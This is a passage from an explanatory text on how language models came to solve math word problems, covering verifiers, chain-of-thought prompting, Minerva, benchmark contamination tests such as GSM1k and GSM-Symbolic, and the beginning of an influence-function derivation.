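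The fine-tuned model, called the generator, wrote 100 solutions to every training problem, about 750,000 in total. A program labelled each solution correct if its final answer was right. The verifier then learned from these labels to estimate, after each token, how likely the solution was to be correct. To solve a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest.

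A solution's label depends only on its final answer, not its reasoning. For the baker problem, a solution that adds 37 and 3 to get 40 and then halves it for no reason would be labeled correct, because its final answer is 20.

The fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters solved 33% of the test problems on its own and 55% with a verifier, according to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). When OpenAI announced the work, it compared this with the performance of a small sample of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60% on problems from the dataset. A model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model alone.

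A verifier can only choose among solutions that the generator has written, so for at least 55% of the problems, at least one of the generator's 100 attempts had the right answer, although a single attempt succeeded only 33% of the time. But when Cobbe and colleagues used the smaller model to generate more than 400 solutions per problem, accuracy began to fall, apparently because the extra attempts included wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

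Cobbe and colleagues also extrapolated from their results without a verifier and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% through fine-tuning alone. Within a few months, a model with 540 billion parameters passed the verifier's 55% without fine-tuning.

### Asking for the steps

That model was PaLM, a base model from Google, and the improvement came from a different prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight example problems for a few-shot prompt. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. A standard prompt follows this problem with only the answer, 11. Their chain-of-thought prompt first shows that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11.

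If the baker problem follows the standard examples, the model will imitate their form and give a number immediately. It has to produce "20" without first writing that there were 60 rolls or that 40 of them were gone, and it could easily produce 23 instead. If the problem follows the worked examples, the model is likely to write down both numbers before it subtracts.

On GSM8K, PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems with the standard prompt and 56.9% with the chain-of-thought prompt. On SVAMP, the set of altered problems on which Patel and colleagues' best solver scored 43.8%, PaLM solved 69.4% with the standard prompt and 79.0% with the chain-of-thought prompt.

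The examples turned out to be mostly unnecessary. Kojima and colleagues gave the model only the problem, followed by the sentence "Let's think step by step." After the model wrote its reasoning, they added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and the model completed it with a number. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 12.5% to 43.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 improved about as much, from 10.4% to 40.7%, but PaLM's result is better evidence about the corpus because PaLM, unlike text-davinci-002, had not been later trained to follow instructions.

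Written steps did not help small models. They lowered the GSM8K score of PaLM with 8 billion parameters from 4.9% to 4.1%, but raised the score of the 62-billion-parameter version from 9.6% to 29.9%. This helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues found that models did worse on MATH when they wrote out a solution first. If steps are independent, a model that gets each one right half the time will get all three steps of the baker problem right one time in eight, while a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will succeed about 86% of the time.

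The larger model also made better use of everyday knowledge. In one problem, Tracy cuts a wire 4 feet long into pieces 6 inches long. The version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest version first converted the 4 feet into 48 inches and got 8 pieces, although the problem didn't include the fact that a foot has 12 inches. Robaidek and colleagues doubted that a solver could learn this kind of fact from math problems alone, but PaLM was trained on a much wider range of text.

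When Wei and colleagues used a calculator to redo the arithmetic in PaLM's written steps, PaLM's score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%. Most of the remaining mistakes must therefore have come from choosing the wrong calculation.

### Why written steps help

Part of the explanation is that a language model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token. To produce a token, GPT-3 passes numbers through its 96 layers once, in order, whether the token is "the" or the answer to a long calculation. If an answer depends on more successive operations than the layers can carry out, the model's answer is a guess.

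The model can start calculating while it reads the problem. At "4 trays of 15 rolls", some of its layers may already be computing 60. But only higher layers can use that result, so a long enough chain of dependent steps will need more layers than the model has. When the model writes "60", the number becomes part of its input, and the next step can start from the first layer. The number also stays in the text, so the model doesn't have to recompute it while working on the 37 and the 3.

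Wei and colleagues tested whether extra tokens alone were enough to improve the model's answers. Their examples put a row of dots before each answer, as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. PaLM did about as well with these examples as with the standard prompt. The extra computation therefore doesn't help the model much by itself, at least when the model hasn't been trained to calculate while writing dots.

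They also put the worked steps after the answer, to test whether the steps helped only by activating relevant knowledge in the model. That didn't help either. Writing only an equation before the answer didn't help much on GSM8K, though it did on problems with one or two steps.

One of their examples suggests why equations were not enough. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping pong game and 25% more in the next 20. Asked for an equation, Google's LaMDA model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, taking a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter of the points. By luck this equals 9, the right total, but LaMDA calculated 6. When it wrote out the steps in words, it found that Mike scored 5 points in the second period and 9 in all.

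Prystawski and colleagues (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute the benefit of written steps more to the corpus than to the network. In their account, text tends to mention closely related things together and distantly related things apart. Written steps help when the corpus covers each link between neighbouring facts but does not directly connect the distant facts in a question.

Suppose that some pages discuss altitude and snow, others discuss snow and school closures, and none mentions both altitude and closures. From the first group, a model could learn that a mountain village has an 80% chance of snow on a winter morning. From the second, it could learn that schools close on 90% of snowy mornings and 10% of others. If altitude affects closures only through snow, the chance that the village school is closed is:

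P(closed | mountain) = P(snow | mountain) × P(closed | snow) + P(no snow | mountain) × P(closed | no snow)
= 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The model's corpus never showed the two ends of this chain together, so a model that answers directly may fall back on how often schools close in general, which might be 30% of the time. If it first writes whether it has snowed and then whether the school is closed, it makes two predictions that it could learn from its corpus. Over many attempts, it will write "closed" about 74% of the time.

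Word problems fit this description well. Probably no page on the web combines 4 trays of 15 rolls with 37 sales and 3 gifts, but many pages multiply containers by their contents or subtract what someone has sold. The limit on computation per token would also make such problems hard to answer directly, so the improvement on GSM8K doesn't show which explanation matters more. The two explanations do differ in principle, because a network with plenty of layers could still fail to connect altitude with closures if its training had never rewarded it for doing so.

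If Prystawski and colleagues are right, a model can learn what it needs to answer a question from a corpus in which no document connects the question's parts. Searching for documents that resemble the question would then miss much of what the model used.

### One network, five scores

The largest version of PaLM has at least five different scores on GSM8K, all from the same parameters. Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues report them:

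| What the model receives and does | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| The problem alone, answered directly | 12.5% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 17.9% |
| The problem and "Let's think step by step" | 43.0% |
| Eight examples with written steps | 56.9% |
| Eight examples with written steps, taking the most common of 40 answers | 74.4% |

Someone who had tried only the first method would have underestimated how much web text teaches a model about word problems. Neither the sentence "Let's think step by step" nor taking a vote adds any mathematics. Eight worked examples add a little, but Wei and colleagues used the same eight on several datasets, and they can hardly have taught PaLM to solve hundreds of varied problems. Most of what it needed for the higher scores must already have been in its parameters.

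The prompt therefore affects what a model appears to have learned. A low score is weak evidence that the corpus lacked something, because the model might score higher with another prompt. The higher scores also took more computation, since the model wrote more tokens, and in the last case wrote 40 solutions instead of one. Any measure of what PaLM learned from its corpus depends on how much computation it may use on each problem.

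### What people expected on MATH

In 2021, nobody knew how much the form of the question mattered, and expectations for MATH were low. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that bigger versions of existing models would not solve it in the foreseeable future and that the field would need new algorithms. They estimated that a score of 40% would take 10³⁵ parameters, which matches a simple extrapolation. Going from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters had raised accuracy from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases.

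In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH from professional forecasters, who could win money for accuracy. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. On 30 June 2022, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored 50.3%. Steinhardt (2022) describes the outcome in *AI forecasting one year in*.

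The forecasters had given this result almost no chance. The website they used limited how much uncertainty they could express, which may explain some of their overconfidence. But Steinhardt had also paid a well-regarded forecasting group, which had no such limit, for a prediction about 2026. The 50.3% result was higher than most of the outcomes the group expected even for that year.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that by June 2023 the best score under the contest's rules had risen to 69.6%, from a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Steinhardt's own forecast, made after Minerva, had been slightly too high.

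### Minerva

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) created Minerva by continuing to train the finished PaLM models to predict the next token, mostly on mathematical text. They collected 17.5 billion tokens from web pages with mathematical formulas and 21 billion from papers on the preprint server arXiv. Their cleaning program removed most of the web formatting but left formulas such as E = mc² intact. About 5% of the training mixture was general text from PaLM's original corpus.

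This additional training came after pretraining, but it used the same task on ordinary documents. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave the model no rewards for right answers and did not train it on the problem sets used for testing. At test time, the MATH prompt contained four solved examples, and the model wrote out its solutions. The table compares PaLM and Minerva when each writes one solution per problem:

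| Parameters | MATH, PaLM | MATH, Minerva | GSM8K, PaLM | GSM8K, Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 56.5% | 58.8% |

Hendrycks and colleagues were right about the effect of increasing size alone. Their trend implies a score of about 10% on MATH for a model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM scored 8.8% at that size. But the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM with about a sixtieth of the parameters, so changing the training text raised scores more than increasing size had.

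Their own results had contained a hint of this. A model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on a collection of mathematical exercises, had done about as well on MATH as a fine-tuned model 130 times larger.

The remaining gain, from 33.6% to 50.3%, came from having the largest Minerva model write 64 solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. Voting works because wrong solutions tend to give different answers, while right ones give the same answer. On GSM8K, voting raised the score from 58.8% to 78.5%. Cobbe and colleagues had projected that reaching 80% would take a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, about 18,000 times as many as Minerva had. Minerva also got more than 80% of ten-digit additions right without a calculator, whereas GPT-3 had solved only about a tenth of five-digit ones.

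The mathematical text made little difference to the largest model's single attempts at GSM8K. PaLM may already have learned most of what it needed for grade-school word problems from general web text, whereas competition problems required material that is rarer there. Alternatively, the largest Minerva may not have trained for long enough, since it processed only 26 billion tokens in the extra stage, compared with 109 billion for the middle-sized one.

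Lewkowycz and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on the training problems in MATH, which improved PaLM significantly but did not help Minerva. Apparently Minerva had already learned from the mathematical pages and papers whatever PaLM could gain from the worked solutions in MATH.

Some of those pages could have contained the test problems. To check, Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that the middle-sized Minerva had solved with the most agreement among its answers, reasoning that it was most likely to have memorised these. They compared the problems and solutions with passages from the mathematical web pages and read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained the problems. They didn't search the papers or PaLM's original corpus, so they could have missed copies there. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems and saw no clear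 drop in accuracy, though with so few problems they could have missed a modest one.

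## Tests with new and altered problems

Lewkowycz and colleagues altered only 20 problems in their check on Minerva, but researchers have since tested models on thousands of new and altered ones. Many models solve an original problem but fail an altered version. Memorisation is just one possible cause, though critics have often concluded that such models only imitate solutions from their training text. A model may also be weak at arithmetic, make mistakes when the problem contains extra text, or misread the situation, and these faults have little to do with whether it saw the problem before.

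### Four grades of novelty

A problem can differ from the training text in several ways. The table applies four of them to the baker problem.

| What is new | Example | What a solver could still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers | 6 trays of 24 rolls, 51 sold, 8 given away | A stored equation for this story |
| The story | A florist with 4 buckets of 15 tulips | A stored equation for every story of this type |
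| The solution structure | The baker sells 36 rolls and divides the rest equally among 3 schools | Familiar steps, joined in an unfamiliar way |
| The difficulty | Twelve days at the bakery, each starting with the previous day's leftovers | Familiar steps, in a longer chain than any in training |

Researchers can easily give a problem new numbers or a new story. Whether its solution structure is new depends on the training text, and outsiders rarely know what that contained. The version with three schools would have been new to Kushman's solver, which had 28 templates, but the web surely has problems in which someone divides up what is left. Researchers who want unfamiliar structures therefore tend to write problems so long or odd that the training text is unlikely to contain a match.

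### Counting the baker's problems

If the number of trays, the rolls per tray, the rolls sold and the rolls given away can each be any whole number from 1 to 999, the story has 999⁴, or about 10¹², versions. The baker has enough rolls in all but about 1% of them. At 30 tokens each, the versions would total 3 × 10¹³ tokens, about 200 times the size of the 156-billion-token corpus that Jurafsky and Martin describe. PaLM has 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters, or roughly one for every two versions.

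A corpus could contain some of these versions, but even a billion of them would be only 0.1% of the total. A model that had only stored the answers to that billion would solve about one in a thousand versions chosen at random, plus a few lucky guesses. The argument is weaker for small numbers. If all four numbers are between 2 and 20, there are only 130,321 versions, which would fit into about 4 million tokens.

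There are too many versions of the problem for a model to look up every answer, but it could still be matching the problem to a template. A program that stores the equation u = n₁ × n₂ − n₃ − n₄, puts each number in the right place and can do arithmetic will solve all 10¹² versions. A model that writes out its steps could even look up some of the arithmetic, since there are only about a million products of two numbers up to 999. Success with new numbers therefore shows that a model has something at least as general as a template. To test whether it has something more general, researchers need to change more than the numbers.

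### A thousand new stories

Zhang and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems with new stories as well as new numbers. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that take about the same number of steps and wrote another to match. In one of the new problems, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants a total profit of $24, and the solver must find the selling price per share, which is $44. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. Zhang and colleagues then dropped 170 of these so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

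A lower score on the new problems would mean little if they were harder, so the difficulty of the two sets was compared in three ways. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem from a group of five, the rest from GSM8K, and succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In a 15-minute contest, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, which suggests that the new set is, if anything, slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training text dates from before GSM8K existed, scored about the same on both sets. This last check is probably the weakest, since these models can solve very few problems in either set.

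The largest drop in score on the new problems was 8 percentage points. Almost all of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models scored lower on them. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop, and Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better on the new set.

Perhaps the developers of the strongest models were more careful to keep GSM8K out of the training text. Or these models may be so good at elementary problems that having seen the test made no difference to their scores. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have removed the test from the training text for that model alone.

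They also looked for more direct signs of contamination. A model usually gives a higher probability to text that it saw in training, so they measured how readily each model would generate the GSM8K test problems:

average log-probability per character = (1/c) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Here c is the number of characters in the problem. Models with higher averages tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would mean a stronger correlation.) This points to partial memorisation, but there are exceptions. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the test problems a fairly low probability. The open mathematical model Llemma assigned them a high probability and had almost no drop, although its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that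 some developers may have collected training problems similar to GSM8K, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Either would raise the score even if the corpus contained no test problems.

So memorisation, or something close to it, inflated some scores, but only by a few points. Phi-2, whose score fell by 6 points, still solved more than half the new problems, which it could not have done by recalling stored test problems. It did about as well on them as a version of Meta's Llama 2 with over 25 times as many parameters.

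### Old stories with new numbers

In the same year, a test that changed much less led to a much harsher verdict. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 test problems from GSM8K and replaced their names and numbers with slots. They added conditions to keep the problems sensible, such as requiring one number to divide evenly by another. A program then filled the slots to make 50 versions of each problem, 5,000 in all. They tested 25 models on these and on harder variants:

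| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (Microsoft) | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied among the 50 sets, which differed only in their names and numbers. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected contamination. They also hypothesised that current models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

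The drop in accuracy with new names and numbers is less certain than it looks. An accuracy of 87% on 100 problems has a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points either way. Making 50 versions of each problem helps less than adding different problems would, because a model tends to get many versions of an easy problem right and many versions of a hard one wrong.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the 25 models again and used a method that allows for this. In simplified form, their statistical model gives the probability p of a correct answer as:

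log(p / (1 − p)) = bᵢ + β × v

The term bᵢ is how easy problem i is for the language model, and v is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original. If β is clearly below zero, new versions are harder even after accounting for differences between problems. This was true for 8 of the 20 models. The true number may be slightly lower, since about one in 20 such tests gives a false alarm when there is no effect, and the count isn't corrected for that.

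Długosz and colleagues also noticed that the new versions contain larger numbers. They added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. The total is about 6.2 for the baker problem and about 7.1 for the version with 6 trays of 24 rolls, 51 sold and 8 given away. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but Długosz and colleagues found a clear shift. When they accounted for this shift, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For those models, weak arithmetic explains the drop at least as well as memorisation does.

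Długosz and colleagues tried to find out more by changing the form of the answer. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the calculations, which again suggests weak arithmetic. The smallest Gemma model recovered when the worked examples in the prompt listed the given quantities before the solution, so it may have had trouble tracking which number belonged to what. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a mathematical model from Mistral, were the only models for which they found no explanation except patterns learned from training data. They stress that all these explanations are guesses from the models' behaviour, and that nobody has yet checked them by examining the networks themselves.

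Figures from Mirzadeh and colleagues for Gemma 2 9B support the same conclusion. The model's written calculations were correct 98.9% of the time on GSM8K and 98.3% of the time on the new versions. Over a four-step solution, that difference would lower its score by about 2 points, but the score fell by 8.

The re-evaluation doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because with only 100 original problems, a drop of a few points is hard to tell from chance. It also covered only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

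Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to an earlier statistical critique by saying that their critics had the wrong idea of reasoning. They argue that a solver that understands a problem should solve every version in which only the names differ, and that one that doesn't understand it should fail them all. Language models often get some versions right and others wrong. It is reasonable to criticize the models as unreliable for this, but inconsistency alone can't show that a model never learned the procedure, because a solver can know a procedure and carry it out unreliably.

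### The smaller kiwis

Długosz and colleagues left out the test that adds an irrelevant clause, where accuracy drops far more. In one of its problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

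GPT-4o, which had lost almost nothing when the names and numbers changed, fell from 94.9% to 63.1% with an extra clause. The drop for o1-preview was about half as large. Memorisation of GSM8K is a poor explanation for this, because GPT-4o solved the same templates almost perfectly without the clause. Arithmetic was not the problem either, since the models correctly calculated 190 − 5, a subtraction they should not have done. The errors came either from the distraction of the extra number or from treating small kiwis as ones that should not be counted.

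Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models were following a pattern from their training text, in which nearly every number in a problem is meant to be used. To test whether examples would correct this, they added eight solved versions of the same problem to the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause. The models they had expected to benefit hardly improved, although some weaker ones did much better.

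Some of the clauses are less fair than others. In another problem, 10 loaves cost $9 each and 10 muffins cost $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. That is wrong on a strict reading, but a person might well assume that the writer mentioned the donation for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores for these problems. Hickendorff's Dutch pupils coped well with an irrelevant number, but that number was part of a plain description, like the baker's oven temperature, and did not suggest an operation. So it is hard to say how much of GPT-4o's 32-point drop a careful reader would have avoided.

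### Two problems in a row

New problems can also be made by joining two old ones. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) chained pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. (This is not the Hosseini who built ARIS.) In one pair, the first problem is to find how many female unicorns are in the Scottish Highlands, given that 27 unicorns are left in the world, a third of them are in the Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, becomes X in the second problem, which is to find the volume of Timothy's locker. Peter's locker has a volume of X cubic inches and is a quarter as big as Zack's, which is half as big as Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

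Even a good solver should do worse on pairs, because it has two chances to go wrong. If a model solves 90% of the first problems and 90% of the second ones, and its errors are independent, it should solve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pairs. Hosseini and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the actual score and this product:

gap = S(pairs) − S(first problems) × S(second problems)

GPT-4o scored only 1.1 points below its expected score. The shortfall was 14.2 points for the cheaper GPT-4o mini, 27.5 for Llama 3 8B and 37.3 for Gemma 2 9B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that specialises in mathematics, solves over 80% of the competition problems in MATH but less than 60% of these pairs.

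Contamination doesn't seem to be the reason. When Hosseini and colleagues gave models the second problems on their own, with a changed number, most did about as well as on the original GSM8K. When the problems were given together, some models made mistakes in the first problem that they did not make when it stood alone, such as overlooking the word "each", so the mere presence of the second problem distracted them. Several also failed the second problem after solving the first correctly. In a follow-up with four models, another problem in the prompt did little harm unless the second problem depended on its answer.

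Training on benchmark-style problems may have hidden this weakness. When Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on GSM8K's training problems, its scores on both single problems and pairs rose at first. With more training, its GSM8K score kept rising while its score on pairs fell. Fine-tuning can thus make a model better at familiar kinds of problems but worse at combining them, even if it has never seen the test problems.

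### Longer and more tangled problems

Adding conditions to a word problem lengthens its solution without joining unrelated stories. In one GSM8K problem that Mirzadeh and colleagues used, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, or $31 in total. In the hardest version, the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get a 25% discount. The call then costs $6.00 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24 before the discount and $18 after it. Adding two such conditions halved Gemma 2 9B's score but hardly affected that of o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to write long chains of thought.

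Problems like this become difficult in several ways at once. In *MathGAP*, Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2025) separated some of these sources of difficulty by generating problems from the structure of their solutions. They treat a solution as a tree that leads from the facts in the problem to the answer. Its depth is the largest number of steps between a fact and the answer, and its width is the number of facts.

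In their main example, Isabella has 17 apples and Lucy has 10 more, so Lucy has 27. John has 11 and Emily has 19, a difference of 8. Lucy has that many more apples than Sam, so Sam has 19. The problem has a depth of 2 and a width of 5. Opedal and colleagues call it nonlinear because the last step combines two results the solver had to work out, Lucy's 27 and the difference of 8. The baker problem is nonlinear too, if the solver first works out that there were 60 rolls and that 40 are gone.

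Linear problems, in which each step uses at most one earlier result, were easier. Accuracy on them usually declined as depth increased from 6 to 10 steps, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stayed close to perfect. On nonlinear problems, the accuracy of all five models in the main experiments, including GPT-4o, approached zero as depth increased to 6. A nonlinear problem of that depth contains about 85 statements. All the starting numbers are between 2 and 20, so the arithmetic in each step is usually easy. Opedal and colleagues found errors in the models' answers where a solution needed a result from much earlier or the unusual rule about equal differences.

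Part of the failure came from the test's limit on output length. In an extra experiment with problems of depth 7, which have about 170 statements each, OpenAI's o1 solved 0.25% when it could write at most 4,096 tokens and 76.5% when it could write 10,000. From the first score alone, a reader would have wrongly concluded that o1 could not solve such problems.

That 76.5% is among the best evidence that a model can go beyond the examples in its training text. Word problems with 170 statements comparing how many apples people have are very rare, and a program generated these for the test. Opedal and colleagues think it unlikely that developers train on similar generated problems, but they can't rule it out. But o1 had a great deal of further training after its training on internet text, so its success doesn't establish that the ability came from that text.

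Then they put the sentences of 100 of these problems in random order. The facts and answers stayed the same, but o1 solved only 5% and DeepSeek's R1 solved 11%, even though both could write up to 25,000 tokens. Finding the next useful fact among 170 shuffled statements is tedious for a person too, and perhaps a larger token limit would have helped again. But in a milder test, moving just one sentence to the front of a short problem lowered the scores of the five older models. Most of their errors came where the moved sentence was needed, and fewer were arithmetic errors. In both tests, the models had the right rules but could not reliably find the facts to apply them to, which does not look like memorisation.

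### When the usual method stops working

Making a problem longer doesn't change the basic method for solving it. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025; not the Huang who built Dolphin18K) looked for small changes that would make that method fail. Twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in MATH in two ways. One version changes the answer but not the method. The other has nearly the same wording but needs a different and harder method.

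In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are chosen at random to give presentations, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit together. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in 10 of them the three sit together, so the probability is 1/12. In the harder version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the people on either side can present in either order, so 20 choices work and the probability is 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as if it only required the three to sit together, and answered 1/12.

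| Model | Original | Same method works | Usual method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B, an open model for mathematics, is a clear case of ordinary memorisation. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's public training set but only 5% of those from the test set. On slightly altered versions of the problems, it solved 7% and 8% respectively.

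The stronger models had no such difficulty with small changes. The last column is harder to interpret because the students deliberately made those problems more difficult, so any solver would do worse on them. Huang and colleagues therefore inspected 20 wrong answers and estimated that memorisation caused about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Both figures are rough because the sample is so small.

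Memorisation has a different meaning here: a model applies a method it has learned without checking that the method still fits. This is a serious fault in a solver, but a model can only misapply a method if it has learned the method and not just an answer. These errors are therefore some evidence that training text can teach procedural knowledge.

### Stories that need interpreting

Most problems in MATH are already in mathematical form. To test how solvers do when they have to find the mathematics first, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, turned abstract competition problems into stories. They took the problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and from part of MATH. A language model drafted the stories, and three experts revised and checked them.

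One AIME problem is to count the ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. In a version rewritten as a story, the three numbers are the outputs of three components in an energy system. A harder version also states the conditions indirectly. Three drones each fly a number of steps, limited by a power of 3. The solver has to work out that the limit is 729 from the fact that 250 steps are allowed and 2,000 are not.

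Turning the problems into stories lowered the scores of 61 models by 13 points on average. Hiding the conditions as well increased the total drop to 20 points for commercial models and 34 for open ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best. On the 2025 examination, it scored 90% on the abstract problems, 80% on the stories and 66.7% with hidden conditions. The examination has only 30 problems, so the drop from 90% to 80% means GPT-5 got three more wrong. On the 2024 examination, it got two more wrong when the problems were turned into stories.

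Cao and colleagues attribute most errors to misread situations. They checked whether models could extract the right mathematical problem from the story, and even GPT-5 did so only 81.4% of the time. When it extracted the right problem, it solved it about 83% of the time, so the mathematics also caused errors. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the rewriting itself. The drones' steps must stay below the limit, while the original problem also allows the number 729. Read literally, the drone problem therefore has a different answer from the original.

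The newest model in these tests is GPT-5, from 2025. AI systems have since proved long-open conjectures, and the best current models would very probably score higher on all of these tests. It is less clear how much of the gap between abstract problems and story problems remains, because a proof starts from a precise statement, which a model solving a story problem first has to work out from the story.

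Some word problems are short and need hardly any mathematics, yet the obvious calculation gives the wrong answer. Suppose Steve buys 4 planks, each 2.5 metres long. How many 1-metre planks can he cut from them? Dividing the total length by 1 gives 10, but each plank yields only 2, with half a metre left over, so the answer is 8. The same calculation would be correct if Steve were filling 1-litre bottles from 4 containers that each held 2.5 litres of water, since he could fill 10.

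In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues take this example from earlier research on schoolchildren. They tested four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, on 287 word problems. The most recent models solved the standard problems almost perfectly, including all 20 from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. They were still weak on problems like the one about the planks, and on nonsensical ones like the captain's age. The problem sets most researchers use contain hardly any problems of these kinds. Of the 213 studies Strohmaier and colleagues reviewed, 146 used GSM8K, whose problems can be solved without considering whether the calculation makes sense in real life.

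They conclude that language models have mastered a superficial way of solving word problems and do not make sense of them. They argue, partly from theory, that a model that completes "three plus two is" with "five" has merely learned which word usually comes next. That could explain a sum as common as this one, but not GPT-3's success with three-digit sums that Brown and colleagues could not find in its training text, or a correct answer to one of the baker's trillion problems.

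Their test results are more convincing as evidence that models misread situations. Schoolchildren make the same mistakes, and the usual explanation is that they have learned to calculate with the numbers in a school problem without thinking about the situation it describes. A language model could pick up this habit from the same kind of problem, because the obvious calculation is usually followed by the right answer, and training to predict the next token rewards whatever usually follows. If so, the wrong answer of 10 planks also comes from the training text, but from a pattern across many problems rather than a stored copy of one.

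## Tracing the ability to particular text

If a model's habit of dividing the planks' total length by 1 comes from a pattern across many school problems, its ability to solve the baker problem might too. The most direct test would be to remove those school problems from the corpus, train the model again and see what it can no longer do. Researchers have done this with small models and large blocks of text. Retraining to test single documents in a large corpus would cost far too much, so they estimate the result instead.

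### The effect of removing one page

Suppose the corpus contains a page on which a market trader multiplies 6 crates by 20 oranges. Testing whether that page helped the model solve the baker problem would require training the model again without it, and testing each of five million pages this way would take five million runs. An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate how removing a page would change the result. The derivation below follows *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024).

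Training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss L over the N documents in the corpus. Now give one document, x, a little extra weight ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) × Σ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε × L(x, θ)

When ε is 0, this is ordinary training. When ε is −1/N, the extra term cancels the document's share of the average, which amounts to removing it. For small ε, the best parameters shift at the rate

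dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

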